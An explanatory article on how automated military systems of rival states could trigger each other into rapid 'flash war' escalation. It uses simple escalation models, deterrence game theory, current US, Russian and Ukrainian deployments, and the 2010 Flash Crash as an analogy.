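# Automated military responses between adversaries and the risk of rapid escalation

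## What automated military response is and how escalation happens

An automated military response is a military action that a machine starts when a trigger occurs, without a new human decision. The machine may follow a fixed rule or use machine learning. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically for decades, because some missiles arrive faster than a crew can react. If two rivals both use such machines, each machine's action can trigger the other's, and a small incident may escalate before anyone in authority understands it.

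In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, dispute a stretch of sea, and both patrol it with uncrewed armed boats. A's boat swerves to avoid a drifting net and ends up heading straight at B's boat from 800 metres away. B's software treats any armed vessel closing head-on within one kilometre as an attacker, so B's boat jams the other boat's radio link and fires a burst across its bow. A's software classes jamming together with gunfire as an attack, so A's boat shoots back, this time to hit, and its alert draws in two more boats. B's missile battery on the shore then detects three hostile vessels converging and launches. Every machine has worked as its builders intended, and the whole exchange has taken about ninety seconds, while the duty officers on both sides are still reading the first alert.

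B's boat was on a hair-trigger, meaning that a weak signal or a short delay was enough to set off its response. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, described this general problem, in which a weapon on high alert misidentifies a routine incident as an attack and responds automatically. A feedback loop followed, in which each side's action triggered the other side's next action. The gain of a response is its strength relative to the action that triggered it. Here the gain stayed above 1, since a swerve drew warning shots, which drew aimed fire, which drew missiles.

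A flash war is a fight that escalates through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether one could happen, by analogy with the "flash crashes" of financial markets. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", to describe the broader idea of combat too fast for humans to control.

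Such a loop can start before either side fires a shot. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), describes a system that estimates a 70 percent chance of enemy aggression and shifts its own forces to a defensive stance. The rival's system detects the shift and scores it as a sign of imminent attack, which appears to confirm its own forecast. Both sides are then responding to predictions about each other, and a small data error can feed the process.

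### The decision cycle

Any military response has four steps: detect something, classify it, decide what to do, and act. Military writers often use a similar model, the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American strategist John Boyd. Software that performs all four steps can complete its side of a feedback loop without a person. If it only detects and classifies, it can still mislead a person, but that person has to decide what to do and act.

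Ship self-defence guns automate all four steps. According to the U.S. Navy, its Phalanx gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, and assesses whether it has killed them. The current version can also engage small surface craft, helicopters and drones, which are more like the ambiguous contact in the invented case. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship systems command, describes a land-based version for use against rockets, artillery and mortars.

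Area air defences, such as the American Patriot missile system, protect a base or a city. Their software tracks and labels incoming objects, and the crew can either make the launch decision or let the software make it. Even when the crew decides, it may defer to the software. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that the Army trained Patriot operators to trust the software when threats required faster reactions than humans are capable of, and links this training to the system's friendly-fire incidents in the Iraq War.

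Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. They vary widely in how much a human controls them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a human piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, though the drone could pursue a chosen target after losing its radio link. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars without an operator choosing among them. The Harpy is relevant to escalation loops because a defensive act triggers it, so an air-defence crew that switches on its radar in alarm makes itself a target.

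Much less is public about cyber defence. Ordinary security software routinely blocks traffic and isolates infected machines by rule, but it is unclear whether any military has software that strikes back by itself. In 2018, Leys judged that anything resembling an autonomous defensive cyberweapon was hypothetical, classified or both.

Planning software mostly covers the early steps. It merges reports from many sensors, ranks threats and suggests which unit should strike which target. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* lists data synthesis, threat analysis and the execution of mission tasks among the functions AI can now perform autonomously. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from another Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that software which picks targets and assigns weapons to them is itself an autonomous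 weapon, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike, and that such software will soon work without an operator in the loop.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

"Automated" covers at least three kinds of system, which fail in different ways. One is a fixed rule, a condition that someone wrote down, like the one-kilometre rule on B's boat. Anyone who has the rule can work out in advance when it will be triggered. It fails when it is applied to something its writer did not think of, such as a fishing net.

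A learned classifier is a program that engineers train on many labelled examples until it can label new ones. It typically produces a score, and the military sets the threshold above which a contact counts as hostile. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Unfamiliar input is a more serious problem. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, observes that an autonomous weapon can be trusted only within the range of data and scenarios used to test it, and that real combat often falls outside that range. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and unanticipated escalation among the novel risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. A crisis between two states that have never fought with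 these systems would be a very unfamiliar environment.

Leys also argues that when two learned systems face each other, one might develop a first-strike strategy that its own commanders never foresaw. The comparison is to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which developed strategies in games against itself that experts described as coming "from an alternate dimension". Testing can reduce the surprise, but militaries have a reason not to make their weapons perfectly predictable, since a more adaptable weapon could then easily defeat them. And because both sides keep replacing their systems, what they learn from one pair of opposing systems may not hold for the next.

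A language-model adviser is a text-generating program that reads reports and drafts assessments or options for a commander. It does not fire weapons. Just Security discusses a more ambitious version that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and execute multi-step actions alongside human staff, and notes that it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories. An adviser affects escalation through the person who reads its advice, so its influence depends on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

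### Where the human stands

Automated military systems are usually described by the human's role in them. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only veto it, and a person out of the loop has no part in the individual action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to the official US terms semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and fully autonomous.

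The definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla is a specific group, but a general class of targets is not, so B's boat, with its rule about any armed vessel, would count as autonomous. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can be a commander's decision about where, when and why to deploy the weapon, which may come hours before it fires. Manual control is not required, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

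A weapon's hardware does not determine how much control its operator has. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each target. In a crisis, a military could quickly stop requiring that approval, and a rival would have trouble detecting the change.

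In practice, the big difference between approval and veto is that if the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one subject only to a veto does. How useful the veto is depends on how much time the person has. A missile at Mach 6 covers roughly two kilometres a second near sea level, so a radar that picks it up 30 kilometres out gives the ship about fifteen seconds. In that time an operator has to notice the alert, judge whether it is right, and overrule a machine that is probably correct, risking the ship if it is. Leys concludes that once the loop moves too fast for human reactions, a supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous". Even a veto used in time stops only the operator's own system, not the adversary's.

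American policy reflects this pressure. Senior officials must normally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and also those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption applies only when the target is equipment, such as a missile, but an enemy's crewless boat would seem to be equipment too. The guns in the invented case could therefore plausibly qualify for the lighter review. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

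### Three routes up the ladder

Strategists picture escalation as a ladder, an ordered list of steps from protest to all-out nuclear war. Herman Kahn's well-known 1965 version had 44 rungs. States can escalate in three ways.

Escalation is deliberate when one side knowingly widens the fight. A government might bomb a rival's patrol base, for example, because it expects the rival to back down. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, a navy might switch its drone blockade to autonomous mode purely as a warning, and the opponent might take the switch for preparation to attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a missile launch caused by a software fault.

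Automated responses make it harder to distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. The firing in the invented case resembles an accident because nobody chose to fire, but officers on both sides had deliberately approved the rules that produced it. Better engineering would prevent faults, but it would do little when both systems work as designed and their rules interact badly.

How far an incident escalates depends partly on crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Sacks fears that autonomous weapons erode it. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the world is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Secrecy about autonomous systems makes it hard to tell what they are for, and their speed gives an advantage to whoever moves first. Many encounters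 between rival machines would begin in the grey zone, which covers hostile activity short of open armed conflict, such as shadowing, jamming or buzzing a ship.

The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports that proponents consider these systems non-escalatory because they reduce the risk to military personnel. A state that loses only a drone has no deaths to avenge. Sacks argues that the lower risk could also encourage escalation, since a government that risks no lives may find it easier to order an aggressive move. However, he thinks an autonomous blockade can be stabilising if it behaves predictably and the opponent knows exactly where the line is. It then works as a tripwire that the opponent has good reason to avoid. Both conditions are hard to meet, and A's boat, which swerved round a net, would have met neither.

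### What militaries field now

American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Just Security knew of no reports by mid-2026 that US forces were using offensive ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons by early September, NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The same article describes a Pentagon push to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. In March the Pentagon had made Maven, its AI-assisted intelligence and targeting software, a formal long-term programme. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal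 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027 for its initial capability. A command of this type needs authorisation from Congress.

Russia and Ukraine have the most experience. According to CSIS, drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine coordinates its drones through battlefield software called Delta, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Most of these drones still need a radio link, and a typical strike takes three to six people. The main exception is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. It is unclear how often the V2U chooses its own targets.

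In 2023, Sacks described China's position on autonomous weapons as ambiguous because Beijing had called for a binding UN prohibition in 2016 and a year later issued the AI plan that underlies its autonomous weapons work. He thought both China and the United States were hesitant to deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that judgement is three years old.

Nobody has recorded a flash war between states. Even the war in Ukraine does not test the risk of one, because the two sides were already fighting when drones arrived in large numbers, and people still choose most of the targets. The case for the risk therefore rests on indirect evidence: theory about systems that react to each other, the 2010 stock market crash, air defences that fired on the wrong target, nuclear false alarms, encounters between drones and crewed forces, wargames and surveys with human participants, and simulations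 in which language models command both sides.

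## Theory: when two reacting systems run out of control

Theorists modelled runaway conflict long before computers could fire weapons, and most of that work also applies to machines. Two sides can provoke each other step by step. Either side can attack because it fears that the other is about to. A leader who hands a decision to a machine can also lose the ability to back down. Each of these mechanisms has a simple model, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not to describe real weapons.

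### The reaction loop

British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations in the first half of the twentieth century. In his equations, each state's armaments grow in proportion to its rival's, shrink because of their cost, and rise by a constant amount that represents old grievances. A simpler version can describe a crisis if actions replace armaments.

Side A answers with *a* times the strength of B's last action, and B answers with *b* times the strength of A's. The numbers *a* and *b* are the two sides' gains. One response from each side multiplies the original shock by *a* × *b*. The shock dies out if this product is below 1 and grows with every round if it is above 1.

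Suppose a shock of strength 10 starts an exchange in which both sides have the same gain and a response follows every two seconds:

| Time | Responses so far | Strength at gain 0.8 | Strength at gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 3.3 | 25 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 0.35 | 154 |
| 60 seconds | 30 | 0.01 | about 2,370 |

If officers made the same decisions by hand and took ten minutes over each, the exchange at a gain of 1.2 would reach only 25 after fifty minutes, and they could telephone each other in the meantime. If the machines responded every second instead of every two, it would pass 560,000 within the first minute. Whether an exchange grows depends on the gain, but faster responses let a growing exchange go further before anyone can stop it. In this model speed does no harm by itself, since at a gain of 0.8 faster machines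 only end the incident sooner.

A government cannot tell from its own gain whether an exchange will escalate, because that depends on the product of both sides' gains. A navy whose boats respond with 0.9 times the force they receive looks restrained, but against a rival with a gain of 1.2 the product is 1.08 and the exchange grows. If boats responded with double the force and the rival's gain were 0.4, the product would be 0.8 and the exchange would shrink. Both militaries keep their rules of engagement secret, so each knows only its own gain.

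*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites a loop of this kind from ordinary commerce. The price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The price climbed for weeks, so even a slow loop can run out of control if nobody is watching. One seller eventually intervened, and the mistake cost nothing because nobody had bought the book at that price. A missile launched by mistake could not be withdrawn so harmlessly.

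One important difference from the model is that real arsenals are finite. Two boats that each carry 100 units of firepower will stop at 100, so they could never reach the figure of 2,370. That limit holds only if the fight stays local. In the invented case of the two patrol boats, an alert brought in more vessels and then a missile battery, and each arrival raised the limit.

The other difference is that weapons respond in steps, since a missile is either fired or not. Suppose each system ignores anything weaker than 5 and answers anything stronger with a 20. A shock of 4 then produces no reaction, while a shock of 6 produces a 20, which draws a 20 in return, and so on until one side runs out of ammunition. A navy that tested its rival with small provocations and saw no response would learn nothing about how the rival responds to a 6. There is also no common unit for comparing a jammed radio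 link with a burst of gunfire, so the gain of a real system is hard to measure even for the people who built it.

Richardson's constant term also applies here. If standing suspicion leads each side to add 2 to every response, an exchange with a gain of 0.8 settles at a strength of 10 instead of dying out. This resembles the persistent low-level harassment of the grey zone.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, apply similar reasoning to swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. They imagine two swarms close together during a severe crisis. The software on each side has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A program might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone might malfunction and move suddenly. Altmann and Sauer argue that either could start a war, and that nobody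 can test such an encounter beforehand, since rival militaries would not share their software.

The scenario's shock and speed are plausible, but it doesn't specify the gain. It allows for the swarms to evade instead of counter-attacking, and if both back away, the gain is well below 1. Programmers choose the swarms' responses in peacetime and can choose rules that lower the gain. The scenario is worrying because they are under pressure to choose rules that raise it, since a swarm may lose its position by evading or win by shooting first.

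### Fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the pressure to strike first around 1960. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

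A small game shows how it works. Two states each decide whether to hold or strike, and these are the results for state A:

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0 | −100 |
| **A strikes** | −20 | −60 |

B faces the same possible losses. Neither side wants a war, since each loses nothing in peace and loses 20 even if its first strike succeeds. But if war is coming anyway, A would much rather lose 60 than 100.

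Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. If A holds, its expected result is −100*p*. If A strikes, its expected result is −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*. Striking is better for A once *p* exceeds one third, so A can have a reason to attack even when it thinks B will probably not strike.

The threshold follows a simple formula, *F* / (*F* + *D*). *F* is the cost of striking first, and *D* is the extra damage from being caught waiting compared with striking at the same time, which here is 100 − 60 = 40. Changes in weapons move both numbers:

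| Situation | *F* | *D* | A strikes if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 1/3 |
| A first strike costs less | 10 | 40 | 1/5 |
| Waiting costs more | 20 | 80 | 1/5 |
| Both changes together | 10 | 80 | 1/9 |
| Retaliation is almost certain and devastating | 90 | 5 | 18/19 |

The last row roughly matches the logic of nuclear deterrence. If each side can retaliate after absorbing an attack (a second-strike capability), striking first gains almost nothing and would be justified only if an enemy attack were almost certain.

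The loop of rival forecasts that Marwala describes could push a state's estimate of the chance of attack past the one-third threshold. Suppose states A and B each put the chance that the other will attack at 25 percent, so neither strikes. A then disperses its drones as a precaution, and B raises its estimate to 35 percent and strikes.

### What faster weapons do to the payoffs

Speed can make a first strike less risky for the attacker, because a victim that loses its command posts in the opening seconds has less to hit back with. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out a nuclear power's command systems, and even its nuclear weapons, so quickly that it could no longer count on retaliating.

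Altmann and Sauer give further reasons why going first could become more attractive. Besides sparing soldiers, small drones are cheap, and a swarm is hard to defend against because it can come from many directions at once. They describe swarms aimed at antennas, sensors and air intakes. They concede that an attacker might have little confidence of disarming a nuclear power this way, but they expect the mere possibility to make both sides more nervous. In the game, this nervousness raises *p* even if *F* does not change.

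The physical obstacles to disarming a nuclear arsenal are large. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that an attacker can find a launcher and still fail to destroy it. A truck-mounted missile can move before the strike arrives. Underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and radio works badly in seawater, so even one submarine is hard to track. To disarm a fleet, an attacker would have to find, follow and sink every missile submarine at nearly the same time, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. This keeps *F* very high. However, a government that wrongly believes its arsenal is vulnerable may still put its forces on higher alert or let field commanders launch without further orders.

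Conventional forces lack that protection, because losing a patrol squadron is survivable and a quick win may seem worth the losses. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the abstract of a talk with the same title, gives his two starting points as faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz concluded that speed could tempt a state to strike first, but that uncertainty might hold it back. An attacker cannot be sure that its own autonomous weapons will work or how the other side's will respond.

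That uncertainty could matter a lot. Suppose a fast first strike brings a loss of 10 if it goes to plan and 80 if it goes wrong, and the attacker sees a 30 percent chance that it will go wrong. The expected loss is then 31, and the threshold rises to about 44 percent, above the original one third. In this example, moderate doubt about the weapons more than cancels the temptation created by their speed. The restraint would weaken as the attacker's confidence in the weapons grew, even if that confidence was unjustified.

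Other articles in the same 2019 journal issue suggest that the payoffs depend on how states build their forces. Grauer reports Jacquelyn Schneider's finding that a crisis is least stable when one or both sides depend on centralised information networks, since each has a reason to hit the other's hub before losing its own. More diffuse networks reduce that incentive. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's formal model of cyberspace shows growing investment by both sides favouring the attacker at first and the defender later. The same pattern might apply to drone swarms, in which case the dangerous period would come early, when swarms can get through because defences are still sparse.

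The speed of conventional fighting can also affect nuclear decisions. Horowitz says in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster win or a quicker loss. A nuclear-armed state that fears the quicker loss may want to be able to act before it is too late. It could delegate launch authority in advance or adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead lands. Horowitz and colleagues add that leaders might escalate because they could no longer tell whether they were losing.

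By contrast, Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear planners have always assumed that a conventional war might go badly and leave them little time, so a rapid defeat would be an extreme version of a problem they have already considered. He thinks this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack on one would also threaten the other.

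### Handing the decision to a machine

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because the other driver is now the only one who can prevent a crash. A state that wants others to believe its threats could use an automated weapon in the same way.

Suppose B is deciding whether to seize a small island that A holds. If A fights back, each side loses 100. If A lets the island go, A loses 20 and B gains 20. Once B's troops have landed, A does better by giving up the island, so its earlier promise to fight is hard to believe, and B lands. Now suppose that A has set its coastal missiles to fire automatically at any landing force. A no longer has a decision to make, and B must choose between losing 100 and leaving things as they are.

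If B puts the chance that the missiles are really automatic at *c*, landing has an expected value of 20(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, which is negative when *c* is above one sixth. Even a fairly weak belief that the missiles are automatic is therefore enough to deter B, at least if B weighs the odds as coolly as the model assumes. Wargames and surveys can test whether people find an automated threat more believable.

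The drawback of this commitment is that the machine can fire by mistake. Without the machine, A loses 20 if B lands, so if a landing is 50 percent likely, A's expected loss is 10. With the machine, A loses 100 whenever the missiles fire at something harmless. Even if the machine deters B perfectly, it is worth having only if the chance of a false trigger during the crisis is below 10 percent. If A would lose 10,000 in the resulting war instead of 100, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. Showing that a system is that reliable would be very difficult, because serious crises are rare and peacetime tests do not reproduce them.

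A harder problem for the strategy is that an adversary cannot see software. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates its response but cannot prove it to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. In the island example, if A has armed the missiles but B thinks A is bluffing, B lands, the missiles fire, and both lose 100. A human leader would have given up the island. A hidden commitment can therefore be worse than none. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, secret, so the system's main purpose cannot have been to influence Washington.

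The commitment would also be hard to prove, even for a state that wanted to. Altmann and Sauer observe that the setting may be one checkbox on a screen. An operator could change it minutes after foreign inspectors left. The same flexibility undermines a threat to respond automatically, because if A can quietly switch its missiles back to manual control, B has reason to expect A to do so when the landing craft appear.

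If both sides make the commitment, the advantage disappears and neither car has a steering wheel. In a footnote, Horowitz and colleagues make a similar point about speed, which can buy time and strengthen deterrence when one side has it but may be harmful when both do. Leaders may be reluctant to make such a commitment. Horowitz thinks many predictions of dangerous automation overlook how strongly leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. That reluctance is reasonable to expect with nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring for a shore battery or a patrol boat, where officers may approve an automatic setting as a routine matter and the head of government may never hear of it.

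### Missile flight time

The, flight times of weapons limit how fast a nuclear exchange can go, however fast the computers are. Altmann and Sauer give flight times of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles, depending on where they are launched, and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, it seems to matter little whether the decision to respond takes ten minutes or a millisecond.

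The objection holds for exchanges in which each side waits to be hit before responding. If the flight time is 30 minutes and people take 10 minutes to decide, a response comes every 40 minutes. A machine that decides instantly shortens this to 30, so the loop runs only a third faster. But if two gunboats are a kilometre apart, a shell takes about two seconds to arrive and an officer might take a minute to decide, so automation makes the loop roughly thirty times faster. In cyberspace, the travel time is a fraction of a second, and almost all the delay comes from people.

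But a state's satellites can detect a launch while the missile is still climbing, and a system that fired on that evidence could launch the state's own missiles long before the first warhead landed. If the rival had a similar system, both arsenals could be in the air within minutes. Flight time slows an exchange only if people use it to check the warning before responding. Altmann and Sauer credit the long flight times of the Cold War with giving people time to discover that alarms were false, an opportunity that automatic launch would remove.

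A slow weapon can also create problems if it cannot be recalled. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo that would cross an ocean without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that at its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. That is plenty of time to negotiate a ceasefire, but if Russia could not recall the torpedo, it would keep heading for its target during the talks. A recall function would help, but it could fail or give hackers a way in, and radio contact underwater is poor.

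The reaction loop therefore matters most at short range and in computer networks, where there is no spare time. For long-range nuclear weapons, governments can preserve time by leaving the decision to people. But a fast local fight could spread to slower and larger weapons. Horowitz and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that hits a regional command post without detecting that the post is also part of the nuclear command system. A cyber tool might also enter a sensitive military network unintentionally. The affected state could mistake either event for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues also consider a third country that hacks one side's autonomous weapon during a limited war and redirects it at a more provocative target, hoping that its two rivals will fight each other.

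### Whether better information calms rivals

Automation could also make a crisis safer. Horowitz and colleagues expect that software that sorts large amounts of sensor data will show leaders much more clearly what an adversary is doing. A leader who can see that the other side's forces are in their barracks has less reason to fear an attack. And a state that knows its preparations would be visible has less to gain from planning a surprise attack. In the surprise-attack game, both effects lower *p*.

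Horowitz argues that software could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner, so they would rely less on snap judgement. Automation could make communications harder to destroy as well. One proposal is a fleet of long-endurance drones that carry military signals if satellites fail. If such backups reduced the loss from being struck first from 100 to 80, *D* would fall to 20 and the threshold would rise from one third to one half. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that AI might help weaker states catch up in conventional strength, since it spreads easily because companies develop most of it. Those states would then have less need to rely on nuclear weapons.

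The same sensors can also do harm, because a system that shows where a rival's missiles are can guide an attack as well as reassure its owner. Suppose better surveillance cuts A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 percent to 15 percent, but also makes A's own first strike more effective, so that *F* drops from 20 to 5. The threshold then falls from one third to one ninth. Before the improvement, A held because 30 percent was below its threshold. Now 15 percent is above the threshold, so A has reason to strike even though it considers an attack only half as likely as before. Better information calms a rivalry if it reveals intentions without making weapons much easier to find and destroy.

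Intentions are harder to detect. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a country preparing a nuclear first strike may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it expects to be attacked. A program also couldn't learn the signs of a surprise nuclear attack from past cases, because no nuclear power has launched one against another. The program would seem accurate for years because nothing happened, so leaders might come to trust it.

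The Soviet KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leadership already feared, and the program's assessments then strengthened those fears. A modern system could process far more data, but it would have the same weakness if officials selected the data with one conclusion in mind.

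The argument that automation is stabilising is therefore strongest for systems that handle messages, protect networks or give people more time. It is weaker for systems that interpret a rival's motives. It barely applies to weapons that fire by themselves at close range, because clearer information does not help if the weapon has already acted on the first reading.

### Which states would take the risk

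Horowitz and colleagues expect the riskiest systems to appeal to states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with a secure arsenal can still retaliate if it misses an early warning, while a state without one may accept more false alarms to avoid being caught by surprise. Horowitz's 2026 article names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted, and partly attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weak conventional forces. It adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines that a few loyal people can control. If this is right, the states most likely to automate are those with the strongest reasons to strike early.

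The risk could also change as militaries gain experience with a technology. Horowitz offers a conceptual curve, without equations, in which trust in a new technology passes through three stages. People trust it too much at first, then too little after some failures, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. He considers the early overconfidence the most dangerous for stability. Too little trust is also risky, since officers might ignore a good system that correctly identifies a false alarm, although a little leftover doubt could protect against automation bias. Real technologies do not always follow this path, and a military could be at different stages with different systems.

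Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic theories. Caitlin Talmadge's study of the Cold War, as summarised by Grauer, found that new nuclear, precision-targeting and command technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves. More often they sped up pressures that came from political and military choices. This is evidence against the idea that fast weapons will start wars on their own, but weaker evidence against the reaction loop, because in the cases she studied people still decided how to respond to what was detected.

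Competition could push governments to remove those people even if none of them wants to. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He also conceded that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

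## The 2010 stock market crash as an analogy

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The term "flash war" comes from this event, the Flash Crash, because trading programs drove much of the fall and nobody intended it. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces their summary. Later accounts sometimes give larger figures. For example, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the fall at over 9 percent in five minutes, which seems to include losses from earlier in the day.

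### What happened on May 6

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when the crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a big sale would push the price down more than usual.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The group automated the sale with a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the group had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

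The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Together, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total. This trading raised the market's volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The E-Mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

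With few other buyers left, the fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent. According to a letter to the SEC from CME Group, the exchange's owner, sales of 1,100 contracts in the last half-second cut the price by 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent. Stop orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a preset level, caused nearly half of that drop in five milliseconds.

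At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the collapse by itself. The order drove prices down while buyers were scarce and the fast traders were inflating the volume.

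Individual shares went through a separate crisis. At about 2:45, automated systems stopped trading at many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, because the firms had programmed them to stop if prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders then met only placeholder bids, which firms post far from the real price to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

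The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some falling shares, but this did not protect them. According to CME Group, orders moved to other trading venues, and more than two minutes after the E-Mini had reopened, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent.

By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3 percent down. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 level.

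### Who or what caused it

The regulators' account starts with the fund's sale, but CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the findings, that "there was no one culprit". He also pointed to bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) used the exchange's transaction records in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared May 6 with the three previous trading days and found that the fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Anyone watching their programs earlier that week would have seen the same behaviour and no harm. A military that judged its automated systems by their record on routine patrols could be misled in the same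 way.

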